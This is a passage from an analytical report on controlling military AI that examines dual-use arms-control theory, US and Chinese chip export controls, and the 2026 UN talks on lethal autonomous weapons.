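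This argument is weaker than it looks. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a state that could quickly win a decisive advantage would prefer a safe deal that gave it the same benefits at lower cost. Such a deal is difficult in practice because the rival would have to concede in advance what it expected to lose later, and the leader would have to believe that these concessions would last. But refusing a deal makes sense only if the leader is very confident in its lead, and Daley thinks that mutual warning becomes plausible when neither side is sure a temporary lead will last. On cheating, Dodge and Hochberg rely mainly on China's record with trade agreements and on comparisons with interwar Germany and the Soviet Union. These precedents are a reason to insist on verification, but they do not show that it would fail.

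### How far the evidence reaches

Vaynman and Volpe hold other factors equal to isolate technology's effect on whether states reach an agreement, and they do not claim that technology decides the outcome. Their forecast that the problems of AI will be insurmountable is therefore stronger than their method can support. Politics may matter more. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before it is worth asking how to enforce one. Dodge and Hochberg cite the strategist Colin Gray, who thought that rivals of this kind could never agree on meaningful limits. A War on the Rocks analysis of past agreements found instead that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

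The results also depend on judgement. Under Vaynman and Volpe's published codebook, researchers weigh each technology's attributes against each other and settle on "high" or "low", and another researcher might settle differently. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology have identical scores: both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biotechnology in the dead zone, because they say chemical weapons have only a niche military role. Chemical weapons are covered by a treaty with intrusive inspections, which the theory rules out for technologies in the dead zone, so placing chemical technology there would contradict the theory. The sceptics could fairly respond that AI is a harder case than either, since it has many military uses as well as many civilian ones.

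The theory is also hard for any result to contradict where it predicts only "modest" prospects. Vaynman and Volpe treat both the failure to limit early rockets and the success of nuclear inspections as strong support. Their reason is that the records show governments worrying about detection in both cases. But these records are better evidence of what made the negotiations hard than of when negotiations will fail.

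A more basic problem with applying the theory to "AI" is that Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that are only components of weapons, merely improve them, or serve to produce them. In an appendix they scored a dozen examples, including electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers, and most landed in the dead zone. They excluded them anyway, because states had little reason to limit them and counting them would have exaggerated the effect of technology. AI as a whole is more like electricity than a battleship, so under the same rule a researcher would study it through particular weapons. Vaynman and Volpe did this with information technology, which they included only as cyber weapons.

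Lamberth and Scharre reach a similar conclusion from history. States that tried to control industrial weapons made rules for submarines and aircraft rather than trying to ban the internal combustion engine. Some of those rules failed, but not because submarines were hard to define. For AI, Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting things that outsiders can see. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how advanced their software is. They could also agree on how uncrewed warships should behave near other ships, regardless of which algorithm steers them.

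Some limits may not need verification. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The year before the agreement, Lamberth and Scharre had pointed out that a rival probably could not observe whether a state kept such a rule.

### The sceptics' reply

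Dividing AI into its separate uses does not always get it out of the dead zone. Drones and cyber weapons are two of the most obvious places to use military AI, and Vaynman and Volpe placed both in the dead zone without considering the AI inside them. A ban on all small armed drones would also cover the simple ones, which an army like Ukraine's would be very reluctant to give up. Writing about motor vehicles between the wars, Coe and Vaynman noted that banning both civilian and military versions avoids the problem of telling them apart, but that such a deal fails if the civilian version is too valuable. The value of civilian AI would be a serious obstacle to a ban of this kind.

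Even a narrow rule would often require inspectors to examine software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest devices that monitor it continuously and report any change. Such devices need further technical progress, and an innocent update on the eve of a conflict might look like a violation. Daley adds that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves its rival uncertain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the first state's fear of espionage. AI speeds up this cycle because the tools that help inspectors find violations also help them work out secrets from harmless-looking data.

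The limits that are still possible despite these obstacles may be the ones that matter least. Lamberth and Scharre themselves find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and the two leaders gave up little with their promise about nuclear launches if neither wanted a machine to make that decision. States do sometimes hold back useful weapons for fear that the enemy will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that this fear was central to whether states obeyed the laws of war. But the fear restrains states only if each side can tell when the other has broken the rule. With many uses of AI, a state would learn of a violation only from its effects, and Vaynman and Volpe accept that it could then respond only after the damage was done.

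## The view that rivals should be denied access

A government that has given up on a treaty can still try to keep its rival from getting the chips, model weights and knowledge needed for AI. This requires neither inspectors nor the rival's consent. Supporters of this approach accept much of the sceptics' argument. They reason that if an army can convert a civilian model cheaply and secretly, it should be stopped earlier, before it has the means to train a model or a finished one to convert.

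In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Feith (2026) called computing power the factor most likely to decide the contest with China, because it allows a country to train larger models and run more experiments. By Feith's figures, the best chips from the American company Nvidia are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Feith attributes much of this lead to export controls. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) quotes the senator as saying that the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority".

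### Chips

The main instrument is the export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes a list of controlled goods defined by their technical performance. A company that wants to send a listed chip to China must apply to BIS, which reviews the application either with a presumption of denial or case by case. Some of the rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology.

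BIS had long controlled chips designed or modified for military use. On 7 October 2022 it began requiring licences to sell powerful commercial chips, and the machines that make them, to any buyer in China, civilian or military. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes a further round, in which BIS blacklisted two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries and required chip factories to get a licence before supplying them. The Biden administration went furthest in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers of access. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

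Trump then reopened the trade in chips somewhat less advanced than the best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The seller must certify that the sale will not delay American orders and that shipments to China will not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The seller must also list remote users in China and several other countries. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The rule depends on distinguishing civilian buyers from military ones, which the United States had stopped trying to do under the October 2022 controls.

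Washington approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. The chips are made in Taiwan, so they go to the United States first, where they incur a 25 percent tariff. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, but in November its interim chief executive said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. By then, about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

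Two days after her remarks, BIS also tightened its rules on remote access to computing capacity, to bring them into line with the limits on physical shipments (BIS 2026). Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been able to rent them over the internet from data centres in other countries. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

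Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give companies with headquarters or parents in China more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million on BIS's scale of processing performance. H200-class chips score less than 21,000 each, so a customer would need more than 570 of them to exceed it. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also require a licence, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company.

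Some in Congress want to go further. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, published a letter in which a coalition asks Congress to review chip exports as it reviews foreign arms sales, and to require devices that verify a chip's location. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news story that Banks's office reposted, reported that three such bills were likely to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The White House opposed them, according to Semafor. Lawfare interprets the dispute partly as a struggle between Congress and the president over who controls export policy.

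### Customers and purposes

Export law can also target a buyer or a use. Since 1997 BIS has kept an Entity List of organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, counts 1,065 organisations in China on the list in April 2025. The number of organisations listed for supporting military use in China rose from 132 just before BIS added Huawei in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. This increase accounts for about two-thirds of all additions over that period.

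A listed company can get around this by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

Export controls work less well for AI itself than for hardware. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that software generally needs a licence if it was specially designed or modified for a controlled item. Basic research and anything in the public domain are usually exempt, so a published crop-recognition model would normally escape control even if an army planned to adapt it. The labelled pictures of tanks used to fine-tune it would be easier to control, because the more a dataset is sorted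 and labelled, the clearer its intended use becomes. But models and datasets cross borders electronically, so officials may need digital forensics to prove that an export took place.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies that operate in the United States, under section 1260H of a defence act for 2021. Asia Times reports that the version published in June 2026 has 188 firms, including Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Listed firms cannot get Pentagon contracts or research funding, but they may still trade with everyone else. Being listed mainly harms their reputation with investors, who may also expect further restrictions. Alibaba says it operates independently of China's armed forces.

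The evidence against particular companies is hard to judge. In 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had given the PLA customer data and information about unpatched software flaws, which Alibaba denied. The public case against BYD includes a 2019 study that describes shared equipment and joint battery research with defence institutes. By that standard, Beijing could list most of the companies that supply the Pentagon's networks. The smartphone maker Xiaomi got off the Pentagon's blacklist after suing, and Kot says some analysts suspect the Pentagon gave way to avoid revealing classified intelligence.

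Alibaba is also one of the ten companies that the US government approved to buy H200s. This is legal, since the 1260H list does not govern exports, but one part of the government has declared Alibaba a military company while another has licensed sales to it as a civilian customer.

### Researchers, weights and new models

Research-security vetting applies the same idea to people. In 2020 Trump barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 required funding agencies to make applicants disclose foreign posts and grants, and universities with large federal research budgets to run their own security programmes. According to Asia Times, the State Department has since argued that China uses academic partnerships and recruitment to obtain American technology for the PLA.

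Such vetting depends on knowing which institutions work for the military, but East China Normal University has won PLA contracts despite its low risk rating. Stricter criteria would catch more such cases but would also keep out many researchers who have nothing to do with the military.

Model weights also need protection against copying. A laboratory can keep the weights on a small number of machines, restrict which staff can copy them and limit how fast data can leave its network. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the AI Diffusion Rule's new export controls on closed weights, meaning those that a developer has not published. BIS did not enforce these controls, and in November 2026 it formally removed them along with most of the rule. Protection of the weights now depends mainly on the companies and on the voluntary partnerships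 in Trump's June memorandum.

On 2 June 2026 Trump also signed an executive order on "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models qualify, according to Klare (2026) in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The agency is also to set up a process for developers to voluntarily submit these models for independent review before release, leaving time to fix flaws. One reason for the order was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding weaknesses in software. The company and the government at first restricted access to it, but experts soon concluded that other companies, including some in China, had similar abilities or would before long.

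The order does not restrict exports, and developers may decline the review, so it does little to deny rivals access. It does, however, give the government a chance to learn what a model can do before a rival gets it.

### China's controls

China restricts exports to the United States in much the same way, by product and by customer. In December 2024 its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users. A second clause of the announcement stopped most sales of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons, to any American buyer, and tightened checks on graphite. The ministry suspended this second clause in November 2025. It has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026).

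The ministry has also temporarily relaxed its blacklists. In April 2025 it banned dual-use exports to 16 American organisations. It later suspended the ban and extended the suspension for two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports the same extension for 11 American organisations that China had barred from trading with it or making new investments there. China links both extensions to its trade talks with the United States. Each country can therefore bring back a set of restrictions early in 2027.

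Beijing also limits what its own companies may import. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the permits Beijing issued in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 H200s, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

### Secrecy

Export controls limit which foreigners may have a technology, while secrecy keeps it from nearly everyone, including scientists at home who might find its faults or build on it.

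The American government has long had the power to impose secrecy on civilians. Under a 1951 law, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes that publication would harm national security, even if the inventor never took public money. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received such an order for an encryption device, and the government withdrew it after protests. In 1977 an NSA employee had written to an engineers' association to warn that presenting cryptography papers at an international conference might break arms-export rules, but the researchers went ahead. In the early 1980s the two sides agreed to a compromise that let researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, much as AI developers can now submit their models.

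In 1985 President Reagan issued a directive saying that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification where national security required control. But it concerns federally funded work at universities and laboratories and distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, so it gives little protection to a company that makes a discovery with its own unreleased model.

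Such a case arose in December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. According to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, a Digg summary of a New York Times report, the agency asked the companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December. They said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

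The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). This argument is weaker the further behind rivals are. If a rival could find the same cryptographic weakness within months, a pause would mostly delay the search for defences. If the rival is years behind, secrecy could give banks and governments time to replace vulnerable systems, though the rival might still suspect that the NSA was using the weakness to read its messages in the meantime.

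Secrecy also makes claims hard to check. On 30 November Anthropic had published other results on cryptography, including a new attack on some methods designed to resist quantum computers. A panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break the current American standards. The public has no comparable assessment of the weaknesses the companies are withholding.

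### How distrust of Chinese companies grew

Kot tries to explain why American controls expanded from particular buyers to the whole of China. Extending Vaynman and Volpe's account, Kot argues that distinguishability also depends on the country that has the technology. A foreign government finds it harder to tell civilian from military use if private firms are subordinate to the state or the civilian and military economies are closely integrated.

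Under Mao, the state ran the Chinese economy and much of it served the army. American officials saw no useful distinction between civilian and military buyers, and from the early 1950s until 1971 they allowed almost no exports to China. By the 1990s China had turned many state-owned enterprises into corporations and was officially supporting private entrepreneurs. American officials became more confident that they could tell civilian and military buyers apart, and in 1996 they set the performance limit for computers sold without a licence more than three times as high for Chinese civilian buyers as for military ones. In 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed a general policy of approving sensitive exports for civilian use. Even in 2020, about 98 percent of the $22.6 billion in controlled dual-use exports to China went without a licence.

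Xi's government then increased its influence over private companies and made military-civil fusion a national strategy. American officials responded by blacklisting more companies, and when that seemed inadequate, they imposed the country-wide controls of October 2022. Kot found the phrase "military-civil fusion" in the official reasons for listing 175 Chinese companies.

The history fits the theory fairly well, but other causes were changing at the same time. In the 1980s the United States knowingly helped China's armed forces because both countries opposed the Soviet Union, so it mattered little whether a buyer was civilian. Distinguishability became important only after Washington began to see the PLA as a threat. Official reasons can also conceal other motives. BIS justified the Huawei listing mainly by citing violations of sanctions on Iran, but Kot thinks that pressure for trade concessions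 also contributed. Kot acknowledges that a study of one country cannot show that the theory applies elsewhere.

The theory does not easily explain the H200 decision, which came after the thesis. Chinese companies had not become noticeably more independent of the state by January 2026, yet the United States loosened its controls. Trump's summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia seem to explain the decision better. Distrust of Chinese companies may make broad controls easier to justify without determining whether a president keeps them.

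### How well denial works

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted chips have reached China, according to a short summary of its findings in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H200 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or perhaps twice that with cooling and the rest of the server, so the total could be around a million chips of that class. The ten approved buyers could have bought that many legally if each had an allowance of 100,000. This is one firm's estimate, and nobody can count smuggled chips precisely.

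Enforcement has been difficult even in prominent cases. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, sold Chinese firms remote access to American chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips. Supporters of denial see such cases as a reason for stricter rules, and can fairly say that China would have had many more chips without controls. But the leaks weaken the claim that chips are easy to withhold because they are physical objects.

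Critics also argue that denial encourages China to replace American chips with its own. Beijing's limits on H200 imports are consistent with this, since Chinese companies want the chips and Washington has allowed their sale. A supporter of denial could answer that China plainly wants independence anyway, so selling to it would only help its armed forces while it catches up. The H200 episode can't show which side is right, because Chinese leaders had by then faced American controls for more than three years and had good reason to distrust the supply. Feith's figures suggest that Chinese chips are still much worse individually, but China can partly compensate by using more chips and more electricity.

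A less familiar objection to selective controls is that they give China's armed forces more reason to use private suppliers. After the United States and its European allies stopped arms sales to China in 1989, the PLA turned increasingly to commercial dual-use technology from abroad, which civilian companies could often import even when arms makers could not. An earlier CSET study that Kot cites found that private companies made up about 61 percent of the PLA's known suppliers of AI equipment in 2020. McFaul and colleagues' later sample is too different to establish a trend, and neither study shows that controls caused one. Country-wide controls remove some of the incentive, since private companies cannot legally import the best chips either, but a firm that is already blacklisted has less to lose by selling to the army.

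The loss of openness is harder to measure. SIPRI warns that export controls on every widely useful model and dataset would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. In the 1990s, some American officials argued that foreign competitors would sell whatever American companies withheld, and that the lost sales would eventually weaken the American armed forces, which relied increasingly on commercial suppliers. Supporters of denial can reply that Nvidia's best chips have no foreign equal, but they cannot say this as confidently about models and research, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek already give capable models away.

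## The view that rules should govern military use and leave research alone

Access controls don't stop an army from using a capable AI model it already has, and anyone can download one from DeepSeek. Many governments would therefore rather regulate how armed forces use AI, whoever developed it.

The crop-recognition model shows how this approach avoids much of the dual-use problem. The rules don't apply while the model only forecasts harvests. Once an army has fine-tuned it to find vehicles and connected it to a drone that attacks them, the army must treat the result as a new weapon. Lawyers review the drone, engineers test it, and the commander who launches it is responsible for what it hits. None of them has to inspect the laboratory that trained the original model, and the laboratory can keep publishing. The disclosure problem largely disappears, because no foreign inspector visits a data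 centre. The detection problem remains, because a rival still can't see whether the army followed the rules.

### The talks in Geneva

States discuss such rules mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it limits. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. The parties held three expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

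In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) quotes their agreement that human responsibility for decisions to use weapons "must be retained". Under the tenth principle, discussions and measures within the CCW "should not hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies". The principle covers only what states do under the CCW, so it does not restrain American chip controls or Chinese blacklists.

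In 2023 the parties gave the group the new task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one work on the same text. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired 30 days of meetings over three years and kept a running draft.

The December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* from the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems) shows how the rules would work. Its first tier bans the use of autonomous weapons that are incapable of complying with the law of war, including any whose effects an army cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. The second tier regulates all other autonomous weapons. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own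 mission without human involvement, and that someone can deactivate it in time or that it disables itself. They should also review each weapon's legality, test it in realistic conditions and train its operators.

Nearly all these duties fall on states and people in the chain of command. The draft touches on research, because states must take the bans into account in design and development and should reduce bias in datasets. An army that buys a commercial model would probably need its supplier's help with this, but no foreign official would be involved. Much of the work would happen during procurement. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, SIPRI presented a study of this stage to the delegates in March 2026. It is when armed forces carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact.

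### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group's final report, adopted on 4 September, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

On the last evening, the chair explained for the record how to read this description. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said that it depends on what a system can do. The group had considered definitions based on a system's primary function or the purpose of its design, but had not adopted them. A state therefore could not exempt its targeting software on the grounds that it began as crop software. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that staff have selected and a class of targets, such as tanks in general, from which the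 system itself chooses what to attack. A weapon that makes this choice still falls within the definition.

The group finished the report behind closed doors. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the final day. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that their users consider ethics, and that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Statements at a public meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, partly support this account. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama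 regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on human judgement. The American delegate called the passages on control and human judgement "critical advances".

The report still contains both tiers, as France's delegate pointed out. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the report does not fully reflect the progress in the talks but is enough to start negotiating a treaty.

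### Who wants what

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It argues that existing law covers weapons that use AI, that such weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide how humans control them. The United States prefers voluntary rules. Its delegate asked for a mandate of several years, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges in which states describe how they apply the law of war to these weapons.

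China's position is less clear. In September its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not mention a treaty. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by a list of features that included being impossible to stop once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban that narrow would barely affect what the PLA buys from civilian companies.

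European governments differ mainly in how firmly they insist on a treaty. Austria wanted negotiations immediately and thought another round of discussion would settle nothing. Switzerland wanted a binding agreement but would accept one that mixed binding and political commitments. France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but offered to work towards whatever had consensus. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support and did not say whether it should lead to a treaty.

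Austria and Belgium were also among the seven countries that led the campaign for a binding protocol, along with Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Support grew from 42 states that called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

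The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter rules than the group agreed on. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the last session, proposes banning the development and use of autonomous weapons that target people. A carmaker could still write software that detects pedestrians, but an army could not build a weapon that attacks whoever the software detects.

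The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren by the time the weapon strikes. Under this rule, an army could use its adapted crop model to target tanks, but not civilian lorries that the enemy has borrowed.

### The decision of 21 November

On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against the resolution, but China did not. The Assembly can only request negotiations, and the decision lay with a CCW review conference in Geneva starting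 on 16 November.

The seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. A clear majority supported Schialer's plan early in the week, but it was dropped in the closed meetings. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the promised "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen still included an instruction for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

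The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. They will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to the legal news site Jurist. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The change of verb probably matters less than the dispute over it suggests, because Russia or the United States could have blocked the result in 2028 even if the mandate had been to negotiate a treaty. Removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions" may do more harm, because opponents can now argue that the instrument need not contain any. The instrument's legal status also matters for the suppliers, since only a binding protocol could narrow what the Pentagon's "any lawful use" contracts cover.

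### Voluntary rules outside the CCW

The most developed voluntary rules are in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. It covers AI throughout the armed forces, so it is broader than the CCW talks. States that endorse it agree to review the legality of their systems, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, test systems for well-defined tasks and keep the ability to switch them off. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

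The declaration first appeared at a summit in The Hague on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, also supported a general call to action there. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Voluntary agreements avoid the CCW's veto, but the two countries with the most military AI can decline to sign them.

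### Where civilian AI causes trouble again

Rules on use still have to define what counts as a weapon, which is difficult when so many of the parts are civilian. Conn (2025) notes that modern weapons already contain many autonomous functions, from navigation to target identification. These functions depend on code and sensors inside the weapon and on outside networks and users' prompts.

Earlier drafts of the UN definition covered only "functionally integrated" components. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under those drafts. The chair said that the new phrase, "operating together", means the same thing. Sari doubts this, because networked sensors and analysis programs can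 work with a weapon in much looser combinations that change from one attack to the next.

Read literally, the definition might include anything that could contribute to an attack. States that have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions might then have to review such components as they do new weapons. The definition could cover a commercial satellite survey that passed coordinates to an autonomous gun, although Sari thinks it is unclear whether the negotiators intended it to be that broad. A company that had never made a weapon might then have to let an army's lawyers examine its product, although rules on use were supposed to have the advantage of leaving civilian developers alone.

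Software updates create a different problem. A drone might find vehicles by itself but wait for an operator to approve each attack. An update that removes the approval step would turn it into an autonomous weapon without changing its hardware. If the drone already carries the necessary software with the autonomous mode switched off, the definition seems to cover it under the chair's test of capability. If the software is still on a server, the definition presumably doesn't cover the drone, and a government could install the software just before a war.

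The December draft asked states to review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon selects or attacks targets. In September the American and French delegates both listed reviews of modified systems among the group's open questions. The answer matters especially for armies that use commercial models, which companies replace often. Hegseth wants the newest models in service within 30 days of release. A new model might choose targets differently from the old one, and a thorough legal review and realistic tests would be hard to finish in a month.

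Many of the most important military uses of commercial AI may fall outside the rules. A decision-support program recommends targets and leaves the attack to a person, so it does not act "without intervention". InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) cites the Washington Post's report that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran, or about one every 90 seconds. Many officers may have shared the checking, so the number alone is not proof that they did it badly. But if a person approves a list too quickly to examine it, the program differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon, and the UN definition would still treat the two as entirely different.

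An outsider would struggle to verify that a human controls a weapon, even one that the rules clearly cover. A drone strike usually looks the same whether or not someone approved it, and any technical signs of autonomy are mostly inside the machine. The December draft left each state to investigate its own violations. It encouraged states to share information about their legal reviews voluntarily, with regard for national security and commercial secrets. In September, Türkiye put on record a stricter reservation that nothing in the final report should restrict legitimate research or require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. India also warned against impeding research and peaceful uses. These positions protect civilian developers, but they also limit access to much of the evidence that could show how a weapon chooses its targets.

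### Law without inspectors

Supporters of these rules can reply that most of the law of war has never depended on inspection. It forbids armies to kill prisoners or attack hospitals, yet no treaty lets a rival's officials accompany an army to see whether it obeys. Governments write the rules into military manuals, train soldiers to follow them and sometimes prosecute those who don't.

The CCW's ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent because lasers are dual-use. The parties adopted it in October 1995, when the US Army was developing a laser that could damage eyesight and a Chinese state arms maker was offering one for sale. The protocol bans using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, or transferring them to anyone. It has no inspection system. Surgeons, manufacturers and telecoms companies continued to use lasers, as did armies for measuring distances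 and guiding bombs. The United States cancelled its project, China later stopped making its weapon, and no army is known to have deployed blinding lasers widely since.

This ban left research alone partly because it depends on a weapon's design. A test based on capability would have covered many ordinary lasers that can blind someone. But a design test would be easy to evade with AI, since an army can repurpose a general model by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other systems. The experts had good reason to choose capability, though it brings more civilian technology under the rules.

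Blinding lasers were also fairly easy to give up. An army could do most of the same things with bullets and missiles, and widespread use of the lasers would have left evidence in the form of many soldiers with distinctive eye injuries. Autonomous drones are much more valuable, particularly when an enemy jams the radio link to the operator. The wounds they cause also do not show whether a person or a machine chose the target, which weakens the fear of retaliation that Morrow described.

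Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that rules could still work if a state would gain little by breaking them. An army would have little reason to break a rule that its drones must be predictable and possible to switch off, since an unreliable drone might attack the army's own vehicles. It would be much more tempted to break a rule that a person must approve every target, because that could slow it down against a faster enemy.

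Yet the United States and Russia reportedly deleted predictability and reliability as well. Military disadvantage is unlikely to explain the American decision. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua story on the Post's investigation, notes that the Pentagon's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains several provisions similar to those deleted in Geneva. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise that directive, and by late September the government had not published a new version. American officials may have wanted to avoid committing internationally to rules they were about to change at home.

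## The view that rules should govern computing power, whoever uses it

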